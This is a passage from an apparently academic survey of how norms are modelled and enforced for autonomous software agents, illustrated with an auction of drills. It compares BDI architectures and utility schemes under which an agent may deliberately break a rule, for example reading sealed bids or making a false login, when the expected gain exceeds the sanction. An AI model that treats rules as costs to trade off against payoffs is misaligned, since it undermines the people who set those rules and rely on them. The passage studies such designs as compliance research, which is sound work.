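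The agent that reads a sealed bid is an innovator in Merton's sense. The price-fixer probably is too, since it seeks the same profit as everybody else by unapproved means. Merton's scheme therefore puts the auction's two main offenders in the same category. Its first dimension is whether people accept an approved goal, and giving up an approved goal is different from pursuing a forbidden one. For example, a ritualist buying agent, which kept submitting correct bids with no interest in winning, would break no rule.

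### State-based and action-based norms

State-based norms concern conditions of the world, while action-based norms concern what agents do, a distinction philosophers call "ought to be" and "ought to do". Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties*, illustrate it with university rules. In Britain a doctoral student's main supervisor must hold a permanent post, which is a norm about a state because it prescribes no particular act. The rule that teachers must not disclose a student's file to outsiders is a norm about an action. Kulicki and colleagues point out that criminal law can also make it an offence to be in possession of a drug or to be carrying a weapon in public, and these offences are most naturally read as forbidden states.

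The distinction recurs under various names. Hjelmblom reports in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* that Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish norms that require an agent to ensure that a condition holds from norms that require it to perform a specific action. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande contrast their action-based norms with earlier work that applied norms to states. In the earlier approach, for example, a vehicle is permitted to be in an intersection while the light is green and loses that permission when the light turns red.

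State-based norms determine which goals are illegal, and action-based norms determine which actions are illegitimate. However, an agent can breach a state-based norm without having an illegal goal, if it brings about the forbidden state without aiming at it.

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven developed a model that includes both kinds of norm. They mark every state and transition of a transition system as green (permitted) or red (forbidden). In their language nC+, a designer writes state permission laws to mark the states and action permission laws to mark the transitions. Kulicki and Trypuz later joined them to write the 2023 paper, which starts with an unmarked system and uses the norms to colour it. Anything that no norm marks red is green. In this model a state of affairs is forbidden if all the states where it holds are red, which is the same test as G ⊆ B.

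Their main example is a building contract. The contractor must finish by a deadline, accidents must not happen, and unsafe working is forbidden. The starting state has five possible transitions, because neither safe nor unsafe working determines whether the job gets finished.

| Way of working | Result at the deadline | Marking by the norm on actions alone | Marking once the link is added |
|---|---|---|---|
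| Safe | work finished | green | green |
| Safe | work unfinished | green | red |
| Unsafe | work finished | red | red |
| Unsafe | work unfinished | red | red |
| Unsafe | accident, work unfinished | red | red |

The contractor who finishes on time by working unsafely is like the agent that reads a sealed bid, because in both cases the result is acceptable but the method is not. The second row is puzzling because the contractor works safely and ends in a forbidden state, yet the transition is green under the norm on actions.

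Sergot and Craven address this row with a constraint linking the two markings, which they call the green-green-green constraint. It requires a green transition that starts in a green state to lead to a green state, so any transition from a permitted state to a forbidden one is itself forbidden. Earlier versions of the model always imposed this constraint. The 2023 paper makes it optional, although its authors still regard it as a fundamental principle that is hard to challenge.

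Suppose the agents that exchange messages in the auction start in a permitted state and end with a price-fixing agreement. At some point they must move from a permitted (green) state to a forbidden (red) one, and the constraint forbids that step. Under the constraint, then, no agent that starts in a permitted state can achieve an illegal goal by permitted steps alone. The corresponding box in the table can contain only agents that have not yet succeeded, or agents that joined when a ring already existed.

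The constraint also turns some norms about states into norms about actions. Kulicki and colleagues prove that if a condition is obligatory and the present state is green, the agent ought to take a step to a state where the condition holds. The contractor therefore ought to finish the work, even though the explicit norm on actions covers only safety.

It remains unclear whose step is at fault when several agents act. If agent A proposes a maximum bid and agent B accepts, the acceptance creates the agreement that the auction house bans, so the constraint marks B's message as a violation but not A's proposal. Sergot (2008), in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems*, distinguishes system norms, which express the designer's view of how the whole system should behave, from agent-specific norms, which guide one agent. The ban is a system norm. To hold A responsible as well, the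 auction house would need an agent-specific norm against proposing an agreement.

### Replanning and giving up a goal

The definitions suggest that illegal goals and illegitimate actions call for different corrections, though this is an inference and not an established result. If an agent's plan contains an illegitimate action, the agent can delete the forbidden pairs from its model and search again for a path to the same goal. Another path may well exist, because the goal contains at least one permitted state. The agent that planned to read the €280 bid can instead estimate its rivals' bids from past auctions. It will sometimes pay more than €281 and sometimes lose the lot, but it can keep its goal.

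Looking for a different way to act doesn't help an agent with an illegal goal, because every path that achieves the goal ends in a forbidden state, even if the steps themselves are permitted. The agent has to drop the goal or broaden it until it includes something permitted. For example, an agent that wanted to get cheap drills through a ring can broaden its goal to getting cheap drills by any means.

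The best time to check for an illegal goal is before planning starts, since any effort spent planning for it is wasted. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Strasser build norms into the choice of goals at the planning stage. Illegitimate actions are harder to catch so early, because the agent may not know which actions it will need until it has a plan. Meneguzzi and Luck's procedure for BDI agents, for example, works on the plans.

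An auction house that wants to correct an agent also has to know whether the fault lies in the agent's goal or its action. Advice to find another way is useful to the agent that read the bid, but a price-fixer might follow it by finding a more secretive way to agree on prices.

### Hard cases

Suppose that two retailers restock in alternate weeks, so their agents bid in alternate weeks and take turns winning. If the rulebook says that taking turns to win counts as price-fixing, the auction is in a forbidden state that neither agent aimed at. Both wanted drills, a permitted goal, and no norm on actions forbade their bids. The green-green-green constraint does not help much, because it marks as forbidden whichever bid completed the pattern, even though that agent did only what the other had done the week before.

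This is a violation without an illegal goal. Slavkovik and colleagues describe unintentional violations as those in which the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. These two agents may know about the ban on price-fixing but not realize that their timetable falls under it. The description would have to be broader to cover them, but it would be odd to call them disobedient. The better remedy is to amend the counts-as rule to require some contact between the agents, as competition law generally does.

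A side effect that the agent foresees is more troublesome. One of the two agents might notice the pattern, realise that it counts as price-fixing, and carry on because the arrangement suits it. Its goal is still to own drills, so the definition classifies the goal as permitted. Criminal law is sometimes stricter. In English murder cases, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to follow from the act and the defendant knew this. A designer who wanted the same strictness could test the states that the agent expects its plan to reach, as well as the states it wants.

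A permitted goal may also have no lawful route. Suppose an agent has missed the registration deadline and can now buy lot 7 only by logging in under another agent's name. Owning the drills is permitted, but every path to that state contains an illegitimate action. The same problem arises when every path to a permitted state passes through a forbidden one. Replanning fails in both situations, and for the moment the agent is no better off than if its goal were illegal.

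That may change, because the agent can register in time for next week's auction, whereas waiting doesn't help a price-fixer. The agent might also decide to break the rule. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) argues that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm that would make an important goal impossible, and uses numerical utilities to let agents compare the importance of goals and norms. This case fits well with Merton's explanation of innovation, which is that people turn to unapproved means when they lack access to approved ones.

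Whether an agent can achieve a goal lawfully can depend on how reliably it must succeed. An agent might want to win lot 7 by exactly one euro. It could lawfully guess the other bids, but this will nearly always fail. If its principal demands near-certainty, the only way is to read the bids. A designer can therefore push an agent towards an illegitimate action just by setting the required success rate too high.

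Plans with several levels blur the distinction between ends and means. Most price-fixers want an agreement only as a means to get cheap stock, yet price-fixing is the standard example here of an illegal goal. The definitions still work if applied to each goal in the plan separately. "Own cheap drills" is permitted, but the sub-goal the agent adopts to achieve it, "Have an agreement with the rivals", is illegal. The agent has to drop the sub-goal but can keep the goal above it and look for another way to achieve it. If the illegal goal is at the top of the plan, there is no higher goal to keep.

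The classification also depends on the wording of the norm, as the sealed bid example shows. The agent that reads a rival's bid has the sub-goal of knowing it before the opening. If the rulebook forbids only reading the bid, this sub-goal is permitted, because the agent might learn the figure innocently, say from an email that the auction house sent to the wrong address. If the rulebook forbids bidders to know a rival's bid before the opening, the sub-goal is illegal, and an agent that receives the stray email is in a forbidden state through no fault of its own. The auction house should probably forbid the reading rather than the knowledge, and perhaps require bidders to report such emails.

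An agent may also hold an illegal goal without achieving it. Suppose it asks a rival to agree on a maximum bid, and the rival declines. Without an agreement, no forbidden state has come about, so the agent has violated nothing unless a separate norm forbids the proposal. Its goal was still illegal, but an illegal goal is not in itself a violation because the kinds of norms discussed so far regulate states and actions, not goals.

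Legal systems treat bare intention similarly but are stricter about attempts. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt only if they intend to commit the offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Competition law also applies before the harm occurs. The European Union's treaties prohibit agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, so firms can break the law by agreeing to fix prices even if prices never change. The auction house's rule likewise forbids the agreement itself, whatever the agents go on to pay. To punish failed proposals as well, the auction house needs an action-based norm against making them. It could apply that norm only to serious proposals, but it would then have to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, which is a problem for detection.

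Failure does not excuse an illegitimate action in the same way. An agent that reads a sealed bid has acted illegitimately even if it then loses the auction. Pardo and Strasser want agents to reason about goals in advance because an agent that revises its goals while acting may already have broken norms, even if it completes only part of the original plan.

The last hard case is a forbidden sequence of permitted actions. In *An Introduction to Engineering Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis Systems*, which is about firms that use each other's waste, Yazdanpanah, Yazan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a firm that accepts an offer before receiving it, where sending, receiving and accepting offers are all permitted. To cover such cases, they add norms on behaviour, meaning whole sequences of states, to the norms on states and actions.

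Suppose the auction has a rule that an agent which has withdrawn its bid for a lot may not bid for that lot again, but bidding and withdrawing are otherwise permitted. If the model's states record only the current bids, the state after a withdrawal is identical to the state before the agent's first bid. Adding the pair of this state and "bid" to C would therefore ban first bids as well as second ones. No choice of B and C can express the rule in this model.

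The remedy is to record more in each state, such as whether the agent has withdrawn. The single state then splits into two, and the auction house can forbid bidding in the state where the agent has withdrawn and permit it in the other. A bid after a withdrawal is then an ordinary illegitimate action. A monitor also needs to know about the earlier withdrawal. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and gives it the norms and the agent's recent actions, from oldest to newest. Such a judge could in principle catch a bid that follows a withdrawal, but only if both actions are recent enough to be listed. It is instructed to consider only the norms and actions provided, so its task does not include detecting an illegal goal that the agent has not yet acted on.

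### Whether one kind reduces to the other

Since a change to the model can turn one kind of norm into another, designers may not need both. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno argue in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* that goals are enough. Agents act to change the state of their environment, and a goal is a state that an agent wants to bring about, so a restriction on actions can be treated as a goal to avoid. Their norms therefore contain a set of "normative goals" but no separate component for actions.

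The difficulty is that different actions can have the same result. López y López and colleagues define an action as a function from one state of the environment to another, so two actions with identical effects are the same action. Reading a sealed bid is then indistinguishable from doing nothing, unless the model records who has read what. Claßen and Delgrande make a related point about how an action is performed. For planning, it is usually enough to specify that closing a door results in a closed door. But a norm may require an agent in a library to close the door gently, and a description of the closed door is not enough to determine whether the agent did so.

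The reduction still works if the state records the action. In Claßen and Delgrande's formalism, each "situation" is the complete history of actions so far, so having eaten a pizza after putting on a napkin is a different situation from having eaten it without one. In a smaller model, the designer can add a marker such as "has read a sealed bid" and forbid every state that contains it.

This works, but each marker can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply the model's size by 1,024. A permanent marker also interferes with the green-green-green constraint, which applies only to steps that start in a green state. Once an agent has read a sealed bid, every later state is red, so if the agent goes on to join a price-fixing ring, the constraint no longer marks that step as forbidden. The designer can avoid this with a marker that lasts for one step only, or with a refinement by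 Sergot and Craven that ranks states by how well they comply with the norms. However, forbidding the action would be simpler than adding a marker and then working around this problem.

The opposite reduction forbids every action that leads to a forbidden state. John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic of 1988 defined prohibited actions this way. Kulicki and colleagues explain why the definition fails, using the example of someone with an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash. Having an overdue debt is a forbidden state, and nothing this person can do today will end it. On Meyer's definition they may not pay their taxes, give flowers to a neighbour or even pay off half the debt, because each of these actions leaves them with an overdue debt.

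The green-green-green constraint avoids this absurdity because it does not apply to steps that start in a forbidden state. For the same reason, it gives the debtor no guidance, so spending the £10,000 on a car is as acceptable as paying off half the debt. Because the norm on states does not rule out buying the car, Kulicki and colleagues add a conditional norm on actions, under which somebody with an overdue debt and money to spend must not avoid paying. This norm forbids buying the car, since the debtor would then be unable to pay.

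They also consider a general rule for getting out of forbidden states. If an agent can take a permitted step to a permitted state, then any step that leaves it in a forbidden state is forbidden. They are less sure of this rule, especially where there are many agents, and the auction example suggests a reason. An agent that could leave a price-fixing ring immediately would be forbidden to pay for last week's lot first, even though the payment would benefit the seller.

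Hjelmblom (2014), in *Normative Positions within Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*, notes a subtle difference between "there being a fence" around an estate and "erecting a fence". Somebody who buys a fenced estate has a fence without having erected one. As a compromise, Hjelmblom's earlier paper forbids actions according to whether a condition becomes true, becomes false, stays true or stays false as a result. There are 16 ways to choose which of these outcomes to forbid, but seven would rule out every possible action in some states. The nine that make sense include forbidding nothing. In the auction, the condition might be that a ring exists. Forbidding it to become true is a ban on forming a ring, and forbidding it to stay true is a ban on keeping one going. To be lenient to agents that inherit an agreement from an earlier version of their software, an auction house could adopt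 the first ban immediately and the second after a month.

Uncertainty creates the most serious problem for reducing norms on states to norms on actions. When an action can have several results, "leads to a forbidden state" can mean that the action might do so or that it certainly will. In the building example, the job may be left unfinished whether the contractor works safely or unsafely. If the contractor must avoid every action that could lead to a forbidden state, both ways of working are forbidden and there is no lawful way to do the job. If only actions certain to lead to one are ruled out, the norms on states forbid nothing.

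Suppose the auction house forbids any agent to owe more than €500. An agent bids €300 on each of two lots and has an independent 50 per cent chance of winning each, so it has a 25 per cent chance of winning both and owing €600. A ban on every action that might breach the limit would prevent the second bid, even though the agent would stay within the limit three times out of four. A ban only on actions sure to breach the limit would allow the bid. The auction house could instead set a threshold, such as a 10 per cent chance of a breach, but it would then have to choose the figure and estimate the odds for every pair of bids.

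Marking transitions, as Sergot and Craven do, avoids the choice by including the result in what the norm evaluates. The second bid is then part of a violation only if the agent wins both lots. This accurately records what happened, but it is of little use to an agent that has to decide before it knows the result. Two agents can also make identical bids with identical information, and only the unlucky one is at fault. Kulicki and colleagues mention "absence of moral luck" as a further principle that a well-formed set of norms might have to satisfy. Forbidding pairs of a state and an action satisfies this principle, because whether an action is legitimate is settled before anyone knows how it turns out. However, somebody must decide in advance which risks are acceptable.

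Yazdanpanah and colleagues instead treat norms on states and actions as special cases of norms on behaviour. A norm on states concerns sequences of length one, and a norm on actions concerns two successive states and the actions that connect them. The reduction is sound in terms of expressive power, but an agent cannot use it to decide whether to replan or give up, because a sequence may be forbidden for where it ends or for a step along the way. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also warn that a system which blocks every bad behaviour may block some good ones.

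A designer therefore has to decide which kind of norm suits a given harm. A norm on states covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. If the auction house forbids price-fixing agreements as such, it does not need to list every channel through which agents could make one. A norm on actions is usually easier to follow, because an agent knows what it is doing even when it cannot predict the result. It is also usually easier to monitor, since the server can log an attempt to open a sealed bid. The auction house thus has good reason to use a state-based norm for price-fixing and an action-based norm for sealed bids.

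## How a programmed agent decides whether to comply

The auction's norms affect a purchase only if the buying agent's program takes them into account between detecting that the shop is short of drills and sending a bid. Most designs for this are for BDI agents, because a program can compare their explicit goals and plans with a norm. An agent that runs on a language model has no explicit list of goals and plans to compare.

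### Where norms enter the BDI cycle

A BDI agent works in a cycle. For the agent that buys drills, one pass might go like this:

1. It updates its beliefs: lot 7 contains drills, and bidding closes at noon.
2. It generates a goal, which is to own lot 7 cheaply.
3. It searches its plan library, a stock of ready-made plans from the programmer, for plans that serve the goal and suit the circumstances.
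4. It selects one of them, which becomes an intention.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan and starts the cycle again.

An agent can take norms into account when it generates goals (step 2), selects a plan (steps 3 and 4) or is about to act (step 5).

The agent should catch an illegal goal, such as a price-fixing agreement, at step 2, before it looks for a plan. This check misses the agent that will read a sealed bid, because its goal of owning cheap drills is permitted.

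The agent should check for that illegitimate action when it selects a plan, since one plan for getting the drills includes reading the bid and another may not. A check here also stops the agent from acting on an illegal goal, but it does not remove the goal. An agent that rejects every plan for reaching a price-fixing agreement still has that goal, so it may search the plan library again on every pass through the cycle.

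A check just before each action accounts for anything that has changed since the agent chose its plan. Suppose an agent bids high at 10:00, intending to withdraw the bid at 11:30 if it finds drills elsewhere, and at 11:00 the auction house forbids withdrawals in the last hour. The plan was lawful when the agent chose it, and a check at 11:30 prevents the violation, but by then the agent is bound by its high bid.

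Obligations usually enter at step 2, because they give the agent something to do. When the agent wins lot 7, it has to acquire the goal of paying. Filtering its plans would not help, because it may not yet have any intention that involves payment.

### Meneguzzi and Luck's procedure

In Meneguzzi and Luck's *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (2009), an agent changes its plan library while it is running. They implemented this in AgentSpeak(L), a BDI programming language in which each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. The agent receives norms as perceptions and can accept or ignore them. After accepting a norm, it waits for the norm's activation condition to hold and then changes its library according to the norm's form.

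| Form of norm | On activation | On expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to bring about a state | add a plan with that state as its goal | remove the added plan |
| Obligation to perform an action | add a plan that performs the action | remove the added plan |
| Prohibition of a state | suppress every plan that would bring the state about | restore the suppressed plans |
| Prohibition of an action | suppress every plan that contains the action | restore the suppressed plans |

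Suppose the buying agent's library has two plans for owning a lot:

```
Peek:      read the rival's bid; bid one euro more
Estimate:  estimate the rivals' bids from past auctions; bid
```

The agent has accepted the ban on reading sealed bids, which is a prohibition of an action.

| Time | Event | Peek | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | no rival has bid, so the ban is inactive | in the library | in the library |
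| 10:00 | a rival bids for lot 7 and the ban becomes active | suppressed | in the library |
| 10:05 | the agent adopts the goal of owning lot 7 | suppressed | selected |
| 12:00 | the auction house opens the bids and the ban expires | restored | in the library |

The norm rules out one of the two plans the agent could otherwise have chosen at 10:05, but the agent keeps its goal. This is the right correction for an illegitimate action.

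Prohibitions of states are harder to apply. To suppress every plan that would lead to a price-fixing agreement, the agent has to know what its actions bring about. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), point out that most BDI interpreters, the programs that run such agents, send actions to the environment without defining their effects. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), also find that BDI platforms lack the look-ahead this kind of norm needs. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, but acknowledge that this is not quite equivalent. In the auction, a ban on accepting a rival's proposal of a maximum bid would cover the usual route to an agreement, but not two agents that settle into taking turns.

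Another limitation of the procedure, according to Meneguzzi and colleagues, is that its norms can refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to all instances of it. They consider this a serious obstacle to wide use. Suppose the agent has a third plan, which reads the bids on a lot and adds them to its records. The agent may lawfully use this plan on lot 6, whose bids are already open. But if the ban covers all instances of the plan, the agent cannot use it on lot 6 until the auction house has opened the bids for lot 7.

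A programmed agent chooses whether to comply only once, when it accepts or ignores a norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that such an agent can ignore norms, and Winikoff and colleagues say that it cannot decide to violate one intentionally. These statements are compatible because the second applies after the agent has accepted the norm. If it has accepted the ban on reading sealed bids, it cannot later decide that reading one is worth a fine.

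### Ranking obligations against desires

Other designs put the norms in different places and leave the agent more or less choice.

| Design | What the norms act on | Can the agent knowingly violate a norm? |
|---|---|---|
| BOID | candidate goals | yes, if the desire has priority over the obligation |
| NoA | plans in a library | no |
| Meneguzzi and Luck | plans in a library | only by not accepting the norm |
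| NBDI | the choice of goals and plans | yes |
| ν-BDI | the ranking of plans | yes, if the plan still has the highest value |
| N-2APL | goals, plans and their schedule | yes, if a goal has priority over the sanction |
| Winikoff and colleagues | a choice inserted into the plan | yes, if it prefers the consequences |

BOID adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of the BDI model. *The BOID Architecture*, by Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, treats all four as components whose outputs can conflict. Each component is a set of if-then rules. The program starts with the known facts, applies a rule whose condition holds, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. When two rules have incompatible conclusions, the program applies the one with the higher priority first, which blocks the other.

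Suppose a buying agent has a desire rule, "if a lot is on sale, have an agreement with the rivals", and an obligation rule, "if a lot is on sale, have no agreement with the rivals". Lot 7 goes on sale. If obligations have priority, the program adds "no agreement", and the desire rule can no longer add its conclusion. If desires have priority, the agent acquires the illegal goal of having an agreement with the rivals. BOID's designers call the first kind of agent social and the second selfish. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) generalises this by classifying agents according to how they resolve such conflicts.

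BOID is well suited to catching illegal goals, because it resolves conflicts between desires and obligations before the agent has a goal to plan for. Illegitimate actions are harder to catch. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, a later development of the architecture, explain that the original was meant to produce goals that an agent could then pursue with standard planning methods. The desire to own cheap drills conflicts with no obligation, so it becomes a goal, and the planner may then propose reading the sealed bid. BOID can still reject this plan, because it has feedback loops for considering all the effects of actions before the agent commits to them, provided that the planner's output includes reading the bid and some rule covers it.

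Few practical systems have used BOID. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the amount of computation that richer languages require, and the difficulty for a designer of seeing how a large set of rules will interact. The last problem would affect an auction agent too, since one new desire rule could change which goals the agent keeps in situations the designer never considered.

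An agent built on NoA (Normative Architecture) always complies with its norms. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, it selects plans from a library so as to observe those norms, and has no goals or values of its own that might conflict with them. This would suit a program that handles payments for the auction house, but would be less suitable for a buying agent, which must also serve a retailer's interests. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that the published examples come from a toy world of blocks and that nobody has reported tests of the design.

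NBDI allows an agent to violate norms and lets norms influence which goals it selects. Winikoff and colleagues note that NBDI, like most of its competitors, requires changes to the underlying BDI software. Criado, Argente and colleagues proposed a design with a similar name in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*. In their line of work, an agent can also consider how sure it is of the facts, how important a norm is in the context and whether the norm applies. This makes the agent very expressive, but Meneguzzi and colleagues doubt that designers could properly set all the numbers this requires, because their combined effect may be unpredictable.

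### Ranking plans instead of removing them

ν-BDI is the design that Meneguzzi, Luck and others proposed in 2015 to replace the editing of plan libraries. (The Greek letter nu stands for "norm" and is also a pun on "new".) The agent keeps all its plans, works out which norms each would fulfil or violate, and picks the plan with the highest utility, a number that represents its overall value:

utility(p) = base(p) + f × w<sub>f</sub> − v × w<sub>v</sub>

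Here base(p) is the value of the goals that plan p achieves, f is the number of norms it fulfils, v is the number it violates, and the two w's are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation.

Suppose Peek has a base value of 60, because it wins the lot more often, Estimate has a base value of 40, and fulfilling a norm adds nothing. If a violation subtracts 30, Peek's value falls to 30 and the agent chooses Estimate. If a violation subtracts 10, Peek's value falls to 50 and the agent reads the bid. In this simple version every violation subtracts the same amount, so the agent treats reading a sealed bid as no worse than paying a day late. A designer could instead give each norm its own weight.

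The paper's worked example is a flood. The plan is to isolate a flooded area, evacuate everybody to a second area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, meaning no more than three areas away. The agent can carry out the plan for area 1 in six ways.

Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the ban on evacuating people to area 2 becomes active only after the first step of the plan. An agent that checked its plan only against the norms active at the start would miss this ban. A ν-BDI agent therefore simulates each version of the plan step by step and updates the norms as it goes. Each version gains one point for each norm it respects and loses one for each norm it breaks. The version that evacuates people to area 3 and sends help from area 4 scores 2, one version breaks both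 norms and scores −2, and the other four score 0.

Norms in ν-BDI can also include numerical limits, such as "no more than three areas away", which avoids the coarseness of the earlier procedure. For example, a single norm could forbid an auction agent to read the bids on any lot numbered 7 or above, and the agent could still read the bids on lot 6.

The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, and it counts an obligation as violated only if the obligation expires while the plan is running. Suppose an agent with €500 in the bank plans to bid €300 on each of two lots, and the plan ends when the bidding closes. Payment is due two days later, so the simulation finds no violation, even though the agent will be unable to pay if it wins both. The programmer can avoid this by including payment in the plan.

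Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and report that the extra reasoning requires a reasonable amount of computation. The test is good evidence that the method is practical to run, but not that it chooses well, because its choices depend on the weights.

### Deadlines and sanctions in N-2APL

An agent that intends to comply with a norm may still run out of time. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) designed the programming language N-2APL for agents that have to fit goals and obligations into a schedule. The institution sends the agent each norm together with its sanction. An obligation becomes a goal with a deadline, and its priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. If a plan would bring about a prohibited state, the agent drops it when avoiding the sanction matters more than the plan's goal.

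The programmer has to supply a ranking of goals and sanctions, and specify how long each plan takes. The agent then goes through its plans from highest to lowest priority. It adds a plan to the schedule if that plan and all those already on it can still meet their deadlines.

Suppose that at 11:30 on Thursday a buying agent has to pay for lot 7 and also has the goal of preparing a bid for lot 9. Each task takes 20 minutes, both are due at noon, and the agent can only do one at a time. If avoiding the €50 fine has the higher priority, the agent pays and misses lot 9. It prepares the bid and accepts the fine if lot 9 has the higher priority, in which case it deliberately disobeys the payment norm only because it doesn't have time for both tasks.

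The agent also abandons an obligation once the deadline has passed, because it will incur the sanction anyway. After noon, the agent that bid for lot 9 therefore has no reason to pay for lot 7. The payment norm has the same gap, and the remedy is again to add a norm for winners who have missed the deadline.

The agent does not always find the best schedule. Suppose three plans have equal priority, and the first is incompatible with both of the others. The agent may schedule the first and achieve one goal when it could have achieved two. Alechina and colleagues accept this because finding the best schedule is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans.

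Several of N-2APL's restrictions are provably necessary to keep the reasoning fast. For example, prohibitions cannot have deadlines in clock time, so an auction house cannot directly ban reading bids before noon. It can instead prohibit the state of having read a bid while it was sealed, because that prohibition never needs to expire.

### Turning a norm into a choice

In Winikoff and colleagues' approach, the programmer converts each norm into a small goal with up to three plans: violate the norm, conform to it, or carry on because it does not apply. The programmer links this goal to the point in the agent's ordinary plans where the norm matters. Their example is a commuter who must have a ticket to travel by train. Just before the agent goes to the station, it pauses, chooses one of the three plans and resumes its journey. If it chooses to conform, it buys a ticket, which was not in its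 original plan. None of the seven earlier approaches in their comparison could add steps this way, and all but one required changes to the BDI platform.

The agent also considers these consequences earlier, when it chooses how to travel. In the example, a ticket costs 1 unit and the agent puts the expected cost of a fine at 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on public services. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 units, so the agent buys it. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2 units, so the agent travels without one. If driving is cheaper than either option, the agent drives, so the norm has changed its plan even though it neither buys a ticket nor risks a fine.

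For a forbidden action, the programmer replaces the action with the norm's goal, and an agent that conforms skips the action. This works for Winikoff and colleagues' example of a phone call on the train, since the journey continues without the call. It works less well for Peek, because an agent that skips the reading has no figure to add a euro to when it reaches the next step, "bid one euro more". The agent needs to foresee the problem when selecting a plan and choose Estimate instead. So far, they have implemented only the commuting scenario and variations on it, and they leave the overhead of running a larger system to future work.

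### Planning with a price on each norm

Apart from BOID, which leaves the planning to a separate planner, the designs so far start from plans that a programmer has written. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* describes an agent that generates plans itself, including those that break norms, and picks the best. The value of a plan π is

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

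The first sum adds up the values v of the goals g that the plan achieves. The second adds up the costs c of the norms n that the plan violates, once for each violation. Unlike ν-BDI, the formula does not reward compliance. The norms concern only actions, so an auction house would have to translate its ban on price-fixing agreements into bans on particular actions.

In the test scenario, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The agent must not build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5 per violation. It must also stop the water supply within two time units of detecting poison, or incur a penalty of 10. The planner found three plans.

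| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital and camp | shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses the third plan, which achieves everything lawfully. If only the first two were available, it would break the shelter ban twice to organise the camp, even though it had a fully lawful plan for the hospital.

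The evaluation consists of this scenario and two mathematical proofs. The proofs show that the program returns only plans that meet the definitions, and that it can find every such plan. They do not cover how long the search takes, and the user has to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment. The paper calls the implementation a proof of concept.

The definitions require a plan to achieve at least one goal, so doing nothing does not count as a plan. This could have bad results. Suppose an agent's only goal is worth 25, and the only way to achieve it breaks a norm with a penalty of 100. The agent carries out this plan, despite its utility of −75, because no available plan has a higher utility. A designer who wants the agent to do nothing in such a case has to add that option, with a utility of zero.

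### Filters, prices and the agent's choice

Meneguzzi and colleagues object that the earlier designs, including the one by Meneguzzi and Luck, limit an agent's autonomy more than the norms themselves do, because a filter prevents the agent from doing what a norm only forbids. If every plan for an important goal breaks some minor rule, the filtered agent fails at the goal. The same objection motivates the earthquake planner.

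The objection is weaker when the agent's owner wants the restriction. A retailer that is responsible for its agent's violations may want an agent that cannot fix prices. This filter also differs from regimentation by the auction house, because it leaves every other agent free to violate the norm, and the retailer can remove it.

Weighing has the opposite problem, because an agent will break any norm if the gain is large enough. Suppose an agent has missed the registration deadline and can bid only by logging in under another agent's name, at a cost of 50. Each lot is worth 20 to it, and it could lawfully gain 5 by buying from another wholesaler instead. For a single lot, the false login is worth 20 − 50 = −30, so the agent goes to the other wholesaler. For three lots, the false login is worth 60 − 50 = 10, so the agent logs in. The violation has become worthwhile because the agent had more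 to buy, even though nothing about the norm or the other agent has changed.

N-2APL does not allow this kind of addition. It only ranks goals and sanctions by priority, and no number of lower-priority goals can outweigh one higher-priority sanction. If avoiding the penalty for a false login ranks above buying a lot, the agent will not make a false login, however many lots it could buy. But an agent that ranks winning lot 7 just above avoiding a €50 fine would incur ten such fines to win it. Alechina and colleagues adopted the ranking to keep the reasoning fast, and they say that the agent's motive is to avoid sanctions, not to fulfil obligations. A norm without a sanction would therefore not affect its decisions.

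Winikoff and colleagues reply that a fine need not be the agent's only reason to comply. People who buy a ticket may also enjoy being good citizens and avoid the embarrassment of an inspection, and the designer can include such considerations without reducing them all to one number. This makes the agent more like a person, but it will still break the norm if it finds the consequences acceptable. The commuter with a factor of 2 weighs an expected fine and a loss of reputation, and still travels without a ticket. Whoever sets the sanctions must decide how severe they should be. None of these calculations covers the separate question of whether there are moral reasons to break a norm.

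Meneguzzi and colleagues' approach lets designers forbid some violations and have the agent weigh others. If all plans have a base value of zero and fulfilling a norm adds nothing, any plan with a foreseeable violation has negative utility, and the agent can discard it at once. A less strict agent could discard only plans with more than a certain number of violations. Designers can also have the agent block plans that violate certain norms and rank the rest. A retailer might have its agent block any plan that involves fixing prices or reading sealed bids, but let it weigh the €50 fine for late payment against a good opportunity elsewhere.

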